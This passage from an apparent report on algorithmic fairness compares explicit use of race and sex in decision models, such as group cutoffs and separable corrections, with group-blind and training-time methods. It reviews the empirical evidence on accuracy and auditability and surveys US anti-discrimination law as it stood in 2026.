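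Removing the term raised the same difficulty as switching off a correction in a trained network. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. The error is positive where the equation overestimated kidney function.

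| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race term | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 equation with the term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New equation, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the race multiplier from the 2009 equation gave a different result from fitting a new equation without it, because the 2009 equation's other coefficients had been fitted with the multiplier in place. The new equation also shifted some of the error from Black patients to everyone else. People could debate the multiplier and calculate its effect because it was visible, but that didn't settle which pattern of errors was fairest.

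Visible use of race made past decisions easier to repair. From 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients on the waiting list who had been delayed by the old kidney-function equations, and to restore their lost time. Because the race multiplier was known, a hospital could remove it from an old estimate by dividing by 1.159.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uncovered a bias that was much harder to see. A commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost, without using race. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra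 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor could not have found the problem by reading the list of inputs, or by changing a patient's race to see whether the score changed, because race was not an input. To find it, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores, race, costs and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital, which few outsiders could get.

The contrast suggests that open use of an attribute makes its effect easier to find, calculate and dispute. But the kidney term's designers added it for accuracy, not as a fairness intervention, and critics thought it caused the unfairness. An earlier equation had included a similar term since 1999, so visibility did not lead to a quick correction. Two cases also can't show that visible problems get fixed more often than hidden ones, because nobody knows how many hidden ones remain.

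### How people judge open use of race and gender

When a model uses a sensitive attribute openly, people can also object to it, and at first most do. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, surveyed 1,009 US adults about tools that predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Among participants who received no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 76% strongly preferred it. For gender, 65% preferred the tool that ignored it.

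Other participants first read a short argument that ignoring race could hurt Black defendants. According to the passage, police often arrest Black men for minor violations for which they let white men go, so three earlier arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a white one. A tool that ignores race would therefore overestimate the Black defendant's risk. These participants were on average close to neutral between the two tools. A similar passage about women also raised support for using gender, although that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers responded much as the public did.

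A third set of participants saw how many defendants each tool would release. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants, people answered almost exactly like those who had received no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people usually assume a tool that uses race will harm Black defendants. Much of the opposition therefore seems to be about expected results, even though participants often said that using race was wrong in itself.

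People disagree more about algorithms that openly favour historically marginalised groups than about those that treat everyone the same. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants across the political spectrum approved of algorithms that treated everyone the same and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated algorithms that favoured marginalised groups as highly as those that treated everyone the same, while conservatives rated them as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, racial minorities approved of algorithms that favoured marginalised groups and members of the dominant racial group did not.

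Some of Lima and colleagues' participants first read that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust, and this had no effect on their opinion of such algorithms. Nyarko and colleagues' result may have differed because their passage showed how ignoring race would distort a particular prediction, while Lima and colleagues' passage described injustice in general. If so, a developer who can point to a separate correction and say what error it fixes is more likely to persuade people than one who only says that a correction is needed. Neither team tested this directly, and both measured whether people approved of a tool, not whether they could work out what it had done.

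## Accuracy, and corrections when the attribute is missing or wrong

Lipton and colleagues proved, with little more than arithmetic, that separate cutoffs for each group are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates. The proof assumes that a lender knows each applicant's group and true chance of repaying, but lenders often know neither.

### Why group cutoffs are the most accurate

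Let $p$ be the probability that someone will repay, given their features and their group. If the lender accepts an applicant with $p = 0.8$, the decision is right with probability 0.8, and if it refuses them, with probability 0.2. Accepting instead of refusing adds $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to the expected number of correct decisions, which is 0.6 here. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Fix the share of each group that the lender accepts. This also fixes the demographic parity gap.
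2. Take any rule with those acceptance rates. Suppose it accepts someone with $p = 0.55$ and refuses someone in the same group with $p = 0.70$. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and adds 2 × (0.70 − 0.55), or 0.30, to the expected number of correct decisions.
3. Keep swapping until no such pair remains. The rule now accepts everyone in that group above some value of $p$ and nobody below it, so it is a cutoff.
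4. Do the same in the other group, which may end up with a different cutoff.
5. A group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates is one of the rules that step 2 could start from. Swapping either improves it or changes nothing, so it can't beat the cutoffs.

In their published proof, Lipton and colleagues pool the groups and assume that the accepted people are those with the highest probabilities overall. This isn't quite right, because a rule with cutoffs of 0.65 for one group and 0.40 for the other rejects someone at 0.60 in the first group and accepts someone at 0.45 in the second. Comparing people only within their own group fixes the proof.

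For the ten invented loan applicants, those two cutoffs give an expected accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 68.5% for a single cutoff of 0.50. A group-blind rule that also accepted three people from each group could achieve at most 65.5%. The theorem still holds if a bad loan costs more than a missed good one, or if the lender must still accept everyone in the disadvantaged group whom it would have accepted before.

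A group-blind rule is as accurate as the cutoffs only if it accepts the same people. This is possible when the permitted features fully reveal the group, as they nearly did in Lohaus and colleagues' photographs of faces. It is not possible in the hair-length model.

The theorem depends on $p$ being the true probability. A score trained without the attribute may rank people wrongly within a group, for example if length of employment predicts the outcome differently for younger and older applicants. Group cutoffs on that score would not correct the ranking.

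Accuracy here also means agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested how much this matters using data on 856 school students. The data include the students' actual results and other people's guesses, based on some facts about each student, about whether the student would succeed. Among models trained on the guesses, fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is one small dataset, but the result is a good reason not to choose a fairness method by its accuracy on labels that the developer suspects are biased.

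### The best rule that can't see the group

The theorem says that group-blind rules lose accuracy but not which of them loses least. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, worked out the most accurate rule for a given limit on unfairness, both with and without the attribute. For demographic parity without the attribute, their formula simplifies to accepting a person with features $x$ when

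$$P(y=1 \mid x) \;>\; \sum_m P(s=m \mid x)\, t_m$$

where $t_m$ is a constant for each group $m$. The right-hand side is a personal cutoff, which averages the group constants according to how likely the person is to belong to each group.

Suppose the constants are 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B. Someone with a 75% chance of belonging to B, given their features, needs a score above 0.45 (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40). If the groups are the same size, someone whose features are uninformative about their group needs a score above 0.50. If the model knows the group, the probabilities become 0 and 1, and the rule reduces to one fixed cutoff per group. For equal opportunity, the group-blind rule instead uses the probability that a person belongs to a group and has a positive label.

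The most accurate group-blind rule therefore treats people according to the group they resemble. A woman whose features resemble a man's is held to a cutoff close to the men's. The short-haired women in Lipton and colleagues' simulation were disadvantaged for the same reason, and a better training method would not necessarily have helped them.

A developer can compute this personal cutoff as a separate step after the model's score. An auditor could then read each applicant's estimated group probability and the resulting cutoff.

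### Thresholds against other fairness methods

In the largest experiment on the question, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six datasets and found that group thresholds, which adjust a finished model, matched or beat every other method they tested. Many researchers have assumed that adjusting a finished model is crude. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis from June 2026, gives the usual view that methods acting during training typically offer the best balance of usefulness and fairness.

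Earlier comparisons were often unfair to thresholds. Researchers usually set the thresholds to remove a gap completely while letting other methods leave some of it, and they compared methods built on different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the second problem by "unprocessing" each fair model, which means choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness, to show how good its scores are.

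One study trained 1,000 models on each of five US census tasks, such as predicting income or employment, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. For each task, the researchers took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and applied group thresholds to limit the equalized odds gap between four racial groups. They repeated this for every permitted size of gap, in steps of one percentage point. At every size, the thresholds did at least as well as all 1,000 models, within the margin of error.

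On two of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from ordinary gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. On the other three, they came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method that had already used race. This complicates the case for choosing thresholds for their transparency, because an auditor who removed the thresholds on those three tasks would still have a model built using race. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores simply because they use far more computing time.

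They also found a way to set thresholds that allow a small gap. Exact equalized odds often requires the lender to decide some cases at random. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five points made the random draws unnecessary, which can make a correction easier to audit.

These results all concern yes-or-no decisions from tabular data. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods and got a similar result, with the thresholds keeping accuracy close to the 78.8% of a model with no fairness method. But when they judged the methods on their scores instead of their decisions, the thresholds did badly. On a health insurance task, their AUC was around 69%, against 81.2% with no fairness method. A threshold turns a score into a decision and discards the ranking, which is a loss if a human will make the final choice.

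*Software Fairness Dilemma (2025)* cites two studies of fairness methods for images and text. One found that methods for images narrowed gaps by making performance worse for every group. The other found that methods for both images and text harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. Either outcome can produce a low fairness gap, so an auditor has to look at each group's results separately to detect it.

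### When correcting a finished model fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which correcting a model after training works very badly. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and one other feature, say a past payment record, predicts it correctly 90% of the time. Among applicants who repay, and among those who don't, the payment record is unrelated to group.

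The most accurate yes-or-no model uses group membership and ignores the payment record, because group membership is more often right when the two disagree. If the developer then tries to correct this model for equalized odds, the correction receives only the model's answer and the person's group, which in this case are the same information. The only way to treat the groups equally is to ignore both, so the corrected model does no better than a coin flip. Yet a model that used only the payment record would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time.

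The correction fails because the first model has discarded the payment record. If that model had reported accurate probabilities, the developer could have recovered the better rule:

| Group | Good payment record | Bad payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly repays | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Mostly defaults | 32.1% | 0.6% |

Cutoffs of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second accept exactly the people with a good payment record.

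Accurate probabilities aren't always available, though. Woodworth and colleagues' second example limits the developer to very simple models, such as those that use only one feature. The best such model again uses only group membership, so no correction can recover the information in the payment record. They conclude that a developer has to consider fairness during training. They propose training with a fairness constraint on half of the data, then correcting the resulting model with the other half.

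Cruz and Hardt reply that these counterexamples did not arise in their data, probably because gradient boosting gave nearly optimal probabilities. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that corrections work well in that situation. Both sides seem to be right, but about different models. People who care about interpretability often choose small models, so they have more reason than most to check whether the score they want to correct leaves out important information.

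### When thresholds widen the gap

Thresholds can also fail because of how a developer sets them. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool, in eight evaluations across areas including criminal justice, lending, health and education. Each evaluation combined a dataset with two or three types of model. The tool narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5 points.

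The five failures with large gaps had simple causes. Some groups in the test data were tiny. The COMPAS data on reoffending, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, whose group could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Elsewhere, the developer's code had set thresholds on the same records that trained the model. A random forest, another way of combining decision trees, almost memorises its training records, so thresholds that suit those records don't suit new people. Narla recalculated the results after dropping groups of fewer than 30 people or setting the thresholds on separate records:

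| Data and model | Gap before and after | Change in the calculation | Recalculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 → 3.0 | None | – |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | None | – |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | Drop tiny groups | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | Drop tiny groups | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Student maths, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Separate records | 23.5 → 0.7 |
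| Health survey, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | Separate records | 8.6 → 3.7 |

There is little evidence that thresholds do harm when the gap is already small. It comes from four cases in two datasets, and two of the three failures involve farm loans, where the "groups" are types of business. Still, a developer has little to gain from correcting a gap of one point and could easily make it worse.

A narrower gap may also hide a drastic change for everyone. On data from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, although about 20% defaulted, and it did so 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. After the correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, which made the two rates nearly equal. Fairness was not the only reason for this change, because the tool also aims for balanced accuracy, which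 gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare defaults are. The same problem affects Narla's accuracy losses, which reach 15.9 points on the law school data.

Narla also noticed that identical runs gave different results, because the tool makes some random choices and the code had not fixed the random seed.

### Missing, wrong and guessed attributes

The main practical weakness of explicit use is that the model needs the attribute for every prediction. Fair message passing needs it for everyone in the graph. A developer who uses a fairness penalty needs it only for the people in the training data, and perhaps only for some of them.

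Many people would rather not disclose a sensitive attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Some job applicants leave out their gender when applying to fields dominated by the opposite sex, because they fear discrimination. The people with missing data may therefore be the ones the correction is meant to help. A lender could give everyone who leaves the question blank a cutoff between the two groups' cutoffs, but members of the disadvantaged group who don't answer would then lose part of the intended benefit.

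Wrong answers cause a different problem. Suppose two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, and a lender chooses group cutoffs that would bring both to 50%. Under the other group's cutoff, 70% of A or 30% of B would get a loan. Now suppose the lender's records have the wrong group for a random 10% of people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate by true group | 52% | 48% |
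| Acceptance rate by recorded group | 48% | 52% |

A is still ahead by four points, but an auditor who uses the lender's records would conclude that B is ahead by four, even though the cutoffs are as easy to read as ever. Real errors may not be random. If ticking a box lowers the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.40, some applicants have a good reason to tick it even if it doesn't apply to them.

Errors in group labels are easier to correct for when the developer knows how common they are. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data (2020)* considers labels that a privacy system has deliberately scrambled, so that nobody can be sure of anyone's true group. In the simplest case, there are two groups, and the system might report the wrong one 10% of the time. If a model never saw the scrambled labels and the groups are equal in size, the gap between recorded groups is 80% of the true gap, so the developer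 can divide by 0.8 to recover it. The paper uses this kind of adjustment to correct a finished model for equalized odds with respect to people's true groups. With two groups, the correction consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of original prediction and scrambled label. An auditor can read these four numbers, but in a lending model, an applicant's chance of a loan would still depend on a label that may be wrong.

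Developers can also guess the attribute from other information, such as a name or neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues warn that if the guess is only weakly related to the real attribute, the developer may underestimate or overestimate the bias. Guessing also removes an advantage of explicit use, because a woman whom the system takes for a man gets the men's cutoff, as she might under a group-blind rule.

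Small groups make this harder. Dividing people by five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands gives 30 groups, each of which may need its own cutoff. Woodworth and colleagues point out that exact equality is often impossible with few people. If one group has two people who would repay and another has three, the acceptance rate among those people can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The rates match only if the lender accepts all five or none.

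They also calculated how many people are enough to tell a rule with no equalized odds gap from one with a gap of at least $\alpha$, with a chance of error below $\delta$:

$$n > \frac{16 \ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2\, P_{min}}$$

Here $P_{min}$ is the share of people in the rarest combination of group and true label. For a 10-point gap, a 5% chance of error and a rarest combination that makes up 2% of people, the formula gives about 517,000 people. This is a conservative guarantee, and far fewer people would usually be enough. Under the formula, halving the rarest share doubles the number required.

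Collecting the attribute also puts applicants' privacy at risk, and better audits increase that risk. An auditor needs a record of each applicant's group to replay a lender's decisions, so the lender must keep sensitive information about everyone who ever applied, including people it turned down, and protect it from theft and misuse. Defrance and colleagues conclude that methods that need the attribute for every prediction are often infeasible in practice.

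### Separate corrections without the attribute

Like Karvonen and Marks's edit for résumé screening, some separate corrections to a score don't need the attribute at prediction time. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, add a small second model to an existing one:

$$f_{fair}(x) = f_{base}(x) + T(x)$$

The base model $f_{base}$ does not change. The correction $T$ uses the same features, and the developer needs to know people's groups only to train it. Training balances keeping the new scores close to the old ones against reducing a fairness penalty the developer chooses.

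For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, Țifrea and colleagues proved that the separate correction gives the same result as including the penalty in the original training. In experiments with neural networks, it also matched the balance of accuracy and fairness achieved by training with a penalty, even when $T$ was linear. On the Adult data, trying a range of penalty strengths took 11.7 minutes with the separate correction, compared with 85.4 minutes when the penalty was part of training.

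The separate correction had a bigger advantage over training with a penalty when few people's groups were known. It kept errors low, while training with a penalty did little better than giving random people the favourable outcome. The base model can learn from everyone, and only the correction depends on the small sample of people whose groups are known.

Țifrea and colleagues also report better results than earlier corrections that use the attribute at prediction time. This is consistent with Lipton and colleagues' theorem, which assumes true probabilities. A group cutoff uses only the base model's score, whereas $T$ takes all the features as input and can make up for some of what the base model missed.

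This design can be fully transparent by Jiang and colleagues' definition. If the developer trained the base model without the attribute, an auditor can remove $T$ to recover exactly the unconstrained model, which isn't possible with fair message passing. The attribute influences $T$ through trained weights, but those weights do nothing else. If the base model and $T$ are both linear, though, a developer could merge them and hide the correction, as with the two-headed network.

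Lenders have another reason to want corrections they can break into parts, because US rules require them to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) presents a method designed for this purpose at the financial company Discover. The method also leaves the original model unchanged and subtracts a weighted sum of simpler functions from its score. Many ways of explaining a score, including Shapley values, are additive, so the explanation of the corrected score is the original explanation minus that of the correction. If debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.30 in the original model and the correction offsets 0.05 of that, the lender can report that debt lowered the final score by 0.25.

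Franks and Miroshnikov offer three kinds of correction:

- The first adds a simple function of each feature, such as a fixed number of points per year of employment.
- The second rescales each feature's contribution to the score. Reducing the effect of debt by 20%, for example, would turn −0.30 into −0.24.
- The third changes the weights on combinations of the decision trees inside the original model.

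In tests on synthetic data with five features, adjusting the trees balanced accuracy and fairness better than the other two corrections did. It had 40 adjustable parameters, while the others had about one per feature. The corrections that were easiest to read were therefore less effective, although the explanations remain additive for all three.

These designs still let an auditor compare results before and after the correction, but they don't let the auditor swap an applicant's group and see what happens. The auditor also can't tell from the formula which group it favours, and needs real cases with known groups to find out.

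The reasons for an individual correction can also be hard to defend. Țifrea and colleagues trained a correction on the Adult data to reduce gender bias, and found that it also varied with marital status and family relationship among people of the same gender. Two women with the same original score could get different corrections because one was married. Separating the correction doesn't remove this unfairness, but it makes it easier to find. If a developer built the hair-length model this way, with a base model that used only experience, the correction would be a short formula that added points for long hair.

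## Legal limits on using sensitive attributes

Separate cutoffs for each group are easy for auditors and lawyers to follow, which also makes them easier to challenge in court than a fairness penalty used in training. If a lender sets cutoffs of 0.60 for one group and 0.55 for another, an applicant in the first group with a score of 0.57 can prove from the rule alone that people in the other group get loans with the same score. If the lender had used a fairness penalty instead, the applicant would need data, experts and perhaps an imitation of the network like the one Lohaus and colleagues built.

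US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), where a battery maker had kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead, the Supreme Court held that good intentions don't excuse an openly discriminatory rule. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking requirement that disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. The Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), after a company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that needed neither.

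Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's own legal advisers, sets out how a case proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
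3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employer whose model favours one group can face a disparate-impact claim if it does nothing, and a disparate-treatment claim if it adjusts people's results by group.

### Test scores and the 1991 ban

The 1991 law also contains the rule most directly relevant to fairness methods. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the ban applies even if the employer's purpose is affirmative action. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service, which had been giving employers aptitude test percentiles calculated within racial groups. Chzhen and colleagues' mapping to a common distribution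 also begins by calculating percentiles within groups.

Separate cutoffs by race or sex in hiring look plainly unlawful if the score counts as a test, but courts haven't settled whether every score a model gives a résumé counts as one. The law's wording is also hard to apply to methods that act during training, because the finished model scores everyone by the same formula.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did much better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city discarded the results. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. But the majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

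An older case suggests that the law may leave room to consider race when designing a test. Nassau County, New York, gave police applicants an exam with 25 parts, then counted only nine, chosen to predict job performance with less racial impact. Applicants who lost out sued, but in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for the county. The county had scored everyone in the same way, and the court did not equate a wish to reduce disparate impact with an intent to discriminate. Choosing exam parts partly for their racial impact is similar to using a fairness penalty to choose a model's weights. However, the decision came ten years before *Ricci*, and another court might now read it narrowly.

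Two more recent rulings make explicit corrections riskier. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The case didn't concern hiring or lending, but the Court objected to racial preferences with no logical end point. A policy of resetting a threshold every year to keep two groups' acceptance rates equal has no end point either. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. A man who loses a job because of a cutoff meant to help women can therefore sue on the same terms as a woman.

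### Rules for credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. Franks and Miroshnikov, who developed their correction at Discover, list "demographic-blindness" first among the properties a lender needs from a fairness method. They explain that the law may prohibit using a sensitive attribute to score an applicant, and that lenders often can't collect it anyway. Outside mortgages, the rules generally stop them from asking about race, so many lenders guess it from surnames and addresses to test their models.

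They also write that the Act prohibits "direct use" of protected attributes when training any model. Yet their own method needs group membership to fit its correction, which reduces the measured difference between the groups' scores. They evidently distinguish between giving a model the attribute as an input and using it to measure bias. That distinction is common in the industry, but it is an interpretation that a court might not accept.

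Age is an exception. The law permits lenders to use applicants' ages explicitly in a statistically sound credit-scoring system, as long as applicants aged 62 or over aren't penalized for their age. An auditor can check compliance with this limit by changing the age on an application.

Lenders have also been able to set up special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and openly use a protected characteristic to decide who was eligible. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, restricted for-profit lenders' use of race, colour, national origin and sex in these programmes.

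### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). NCLC, a consumer-law group, opposes the change.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposed changes to Regulation B, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

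The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact before the rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A written cutoff that differs by race is very direct evidence of this kind. A lender that openly corrects a racial gap may now face more risk from this regulator than one that leaves the gap alone.

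The federal housing department, HUD, is moving more slowly. In January 2026, it proposed removing its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages (HUD, 2026). In August, it proposed doing the same for organisations that receive its funding, following a Justice Department rule of December 2025 (HUD, 2026). HUD argued that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to examine outcomes by race and change them. Williams (2026) reports in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* that comments on the August proposal closed on 9 October. HUD had apparently finalised neither proposal by early December.

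In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office would presume that tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination. Three weeks later, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. It also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 1978 guidelines are the source of the 80% rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected at the highest rate.

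The Office argues in the opinion that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, a view that would affect nearly every fairness method. By that reasoning, a fairness penalty, swapped training labels and a correction that never reads the attribute are all as suspect as separate written cutoffs for two groups. The Office also cites *SFFA* for the view that racial classifications are "no less 'inherently suspect' when made secretly than when made openly". If courts accepted both arguments, hiding the attribute in the weights would have no legal advantage except making its use harder to prove.

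There are good reasons to doubt that courts will accept all of the opinion. In a rebuttal published on 1 July and summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. They also point out that Title VII has always covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer intended. In 2023, an appeals court rejected a challenge to a similar race-neutral policy at a selective Virginia high school, which had changed its admissions criteria partly to increase diversity. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case, over a dissent that the Office cites.

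### Claims that remain available

None of these agency decisions repeals a statute. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind courts, and Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. Withdrawing the 1978 guidelines could hurt employers, because they could still be sued but would lose an accepted way to show that a test is valid.

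In July 2024, the judge in Derek Mobley's case against Workday dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. Like Mobley, an applicant who can't see inside a hiring model will often have evidence of unequal results but none of intent. Part of Mobley's case concerns age, which the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address.

Lenders can also still face disparate-impact claims over home loans, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. State laws can still cover these products. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under state consumer-protection law as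 well as federal credit law, and New Jersey has recently adopted its own disparate-impact rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Some state and local rules deal specifically with AI in hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. In California, whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case. New York City requires annual audits that compare selection rates by sex and race. These audits can be done without knowing where the model used sex or race.

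A national company may thus have to explain to a state attorney general why it left a gap between groups, and to a federal agency why it closed one.

### Does moving the attribute into training help?

Many developers assume that a group-blind model avoids disparate treatment. Legal scholars disagree about this, and part of the disagreement is about timing.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that New Haven lost *Ricci* because it changed the outcome after seeing who had succeeded. By their reasoning, building fairness into a model's design is legally safer than changing scores afterwards, because nobody has yet formed expectations based on a score. A fairness penalty would therefore be safer than a threshold, although an auditor can learn much less from the penalty.

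Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that this reads too much into *Ricci*. The firefighters had studied for a particular exam and taken it. If an employer audits its model, finds a bias and changes the model for future applicants, those applicants haven't relied on the old version. Kim's reading seems better, because otherwise a company would have to keep using a model it knew to be biased. But her reading doesn't make group cutoffs in hiring legal, since the 1991 ban applies however early the employer announces them.

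In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent questioned whether using sensitive attributes during training is legally safe. Bent argued that a developer who writes race into a fairness constraint intends race to affect the results, because the constraint would otherwise be pointless. The code records that intent, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race as an input. Bent nevertheless concluded that some constraints could be lawful as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed limited plans of that kind in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), if they were temporary and didn't unnecessarily harm other workers. The Court hasn't overruled either case, but Bent wrote before *SFFA*, and the Office of Legal Counsel now suggests that later decisions have undermined both.

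In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argued that much of this work isn't affirmative action. Developers make hundreds of choices about data, labels and features, and no applicant has a right to the model that ignoring race would have produced. Removing a source of bias is therefore ordinary non-discrimination and needs no special defence. When several models are equally accurate, choosing the one with the smallest gap between racial groups is an easy case, because the developer uses race only to compare the models.

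Kim's argument implies that a more transparent fairness method can be harder to defend legally. A separable correction step lets an auditor list the people whose results changed, but that list also identifies everyone who could claim that they would have received the loan if the lender had ignored their group. A developer who trains with a fairness penalty never produces an uncorrected score, and so can more easily argue that there is no baseline for such a claim.

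In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defended some uses of race at decision time. Suppose that unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A tool could use a defendant's race only to decide whether to count housing. This would make the tool more accurate without adding points to anyone's score for race itself. Hellman argued that the law does not treat every use of a racial category as disparate treatment, and that this use may be lawful.

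Hellman's position has some support from *State v. Loomis* (2016) when the attribute is sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score that used gender, reasoning that this made the score more accurate. But the defendant hadn't brought an equal protection claim, and courts scrutinise race more strictly than sex. After *SFFA*, few companies would want to be the first to test Hellman's argument in a case about race.

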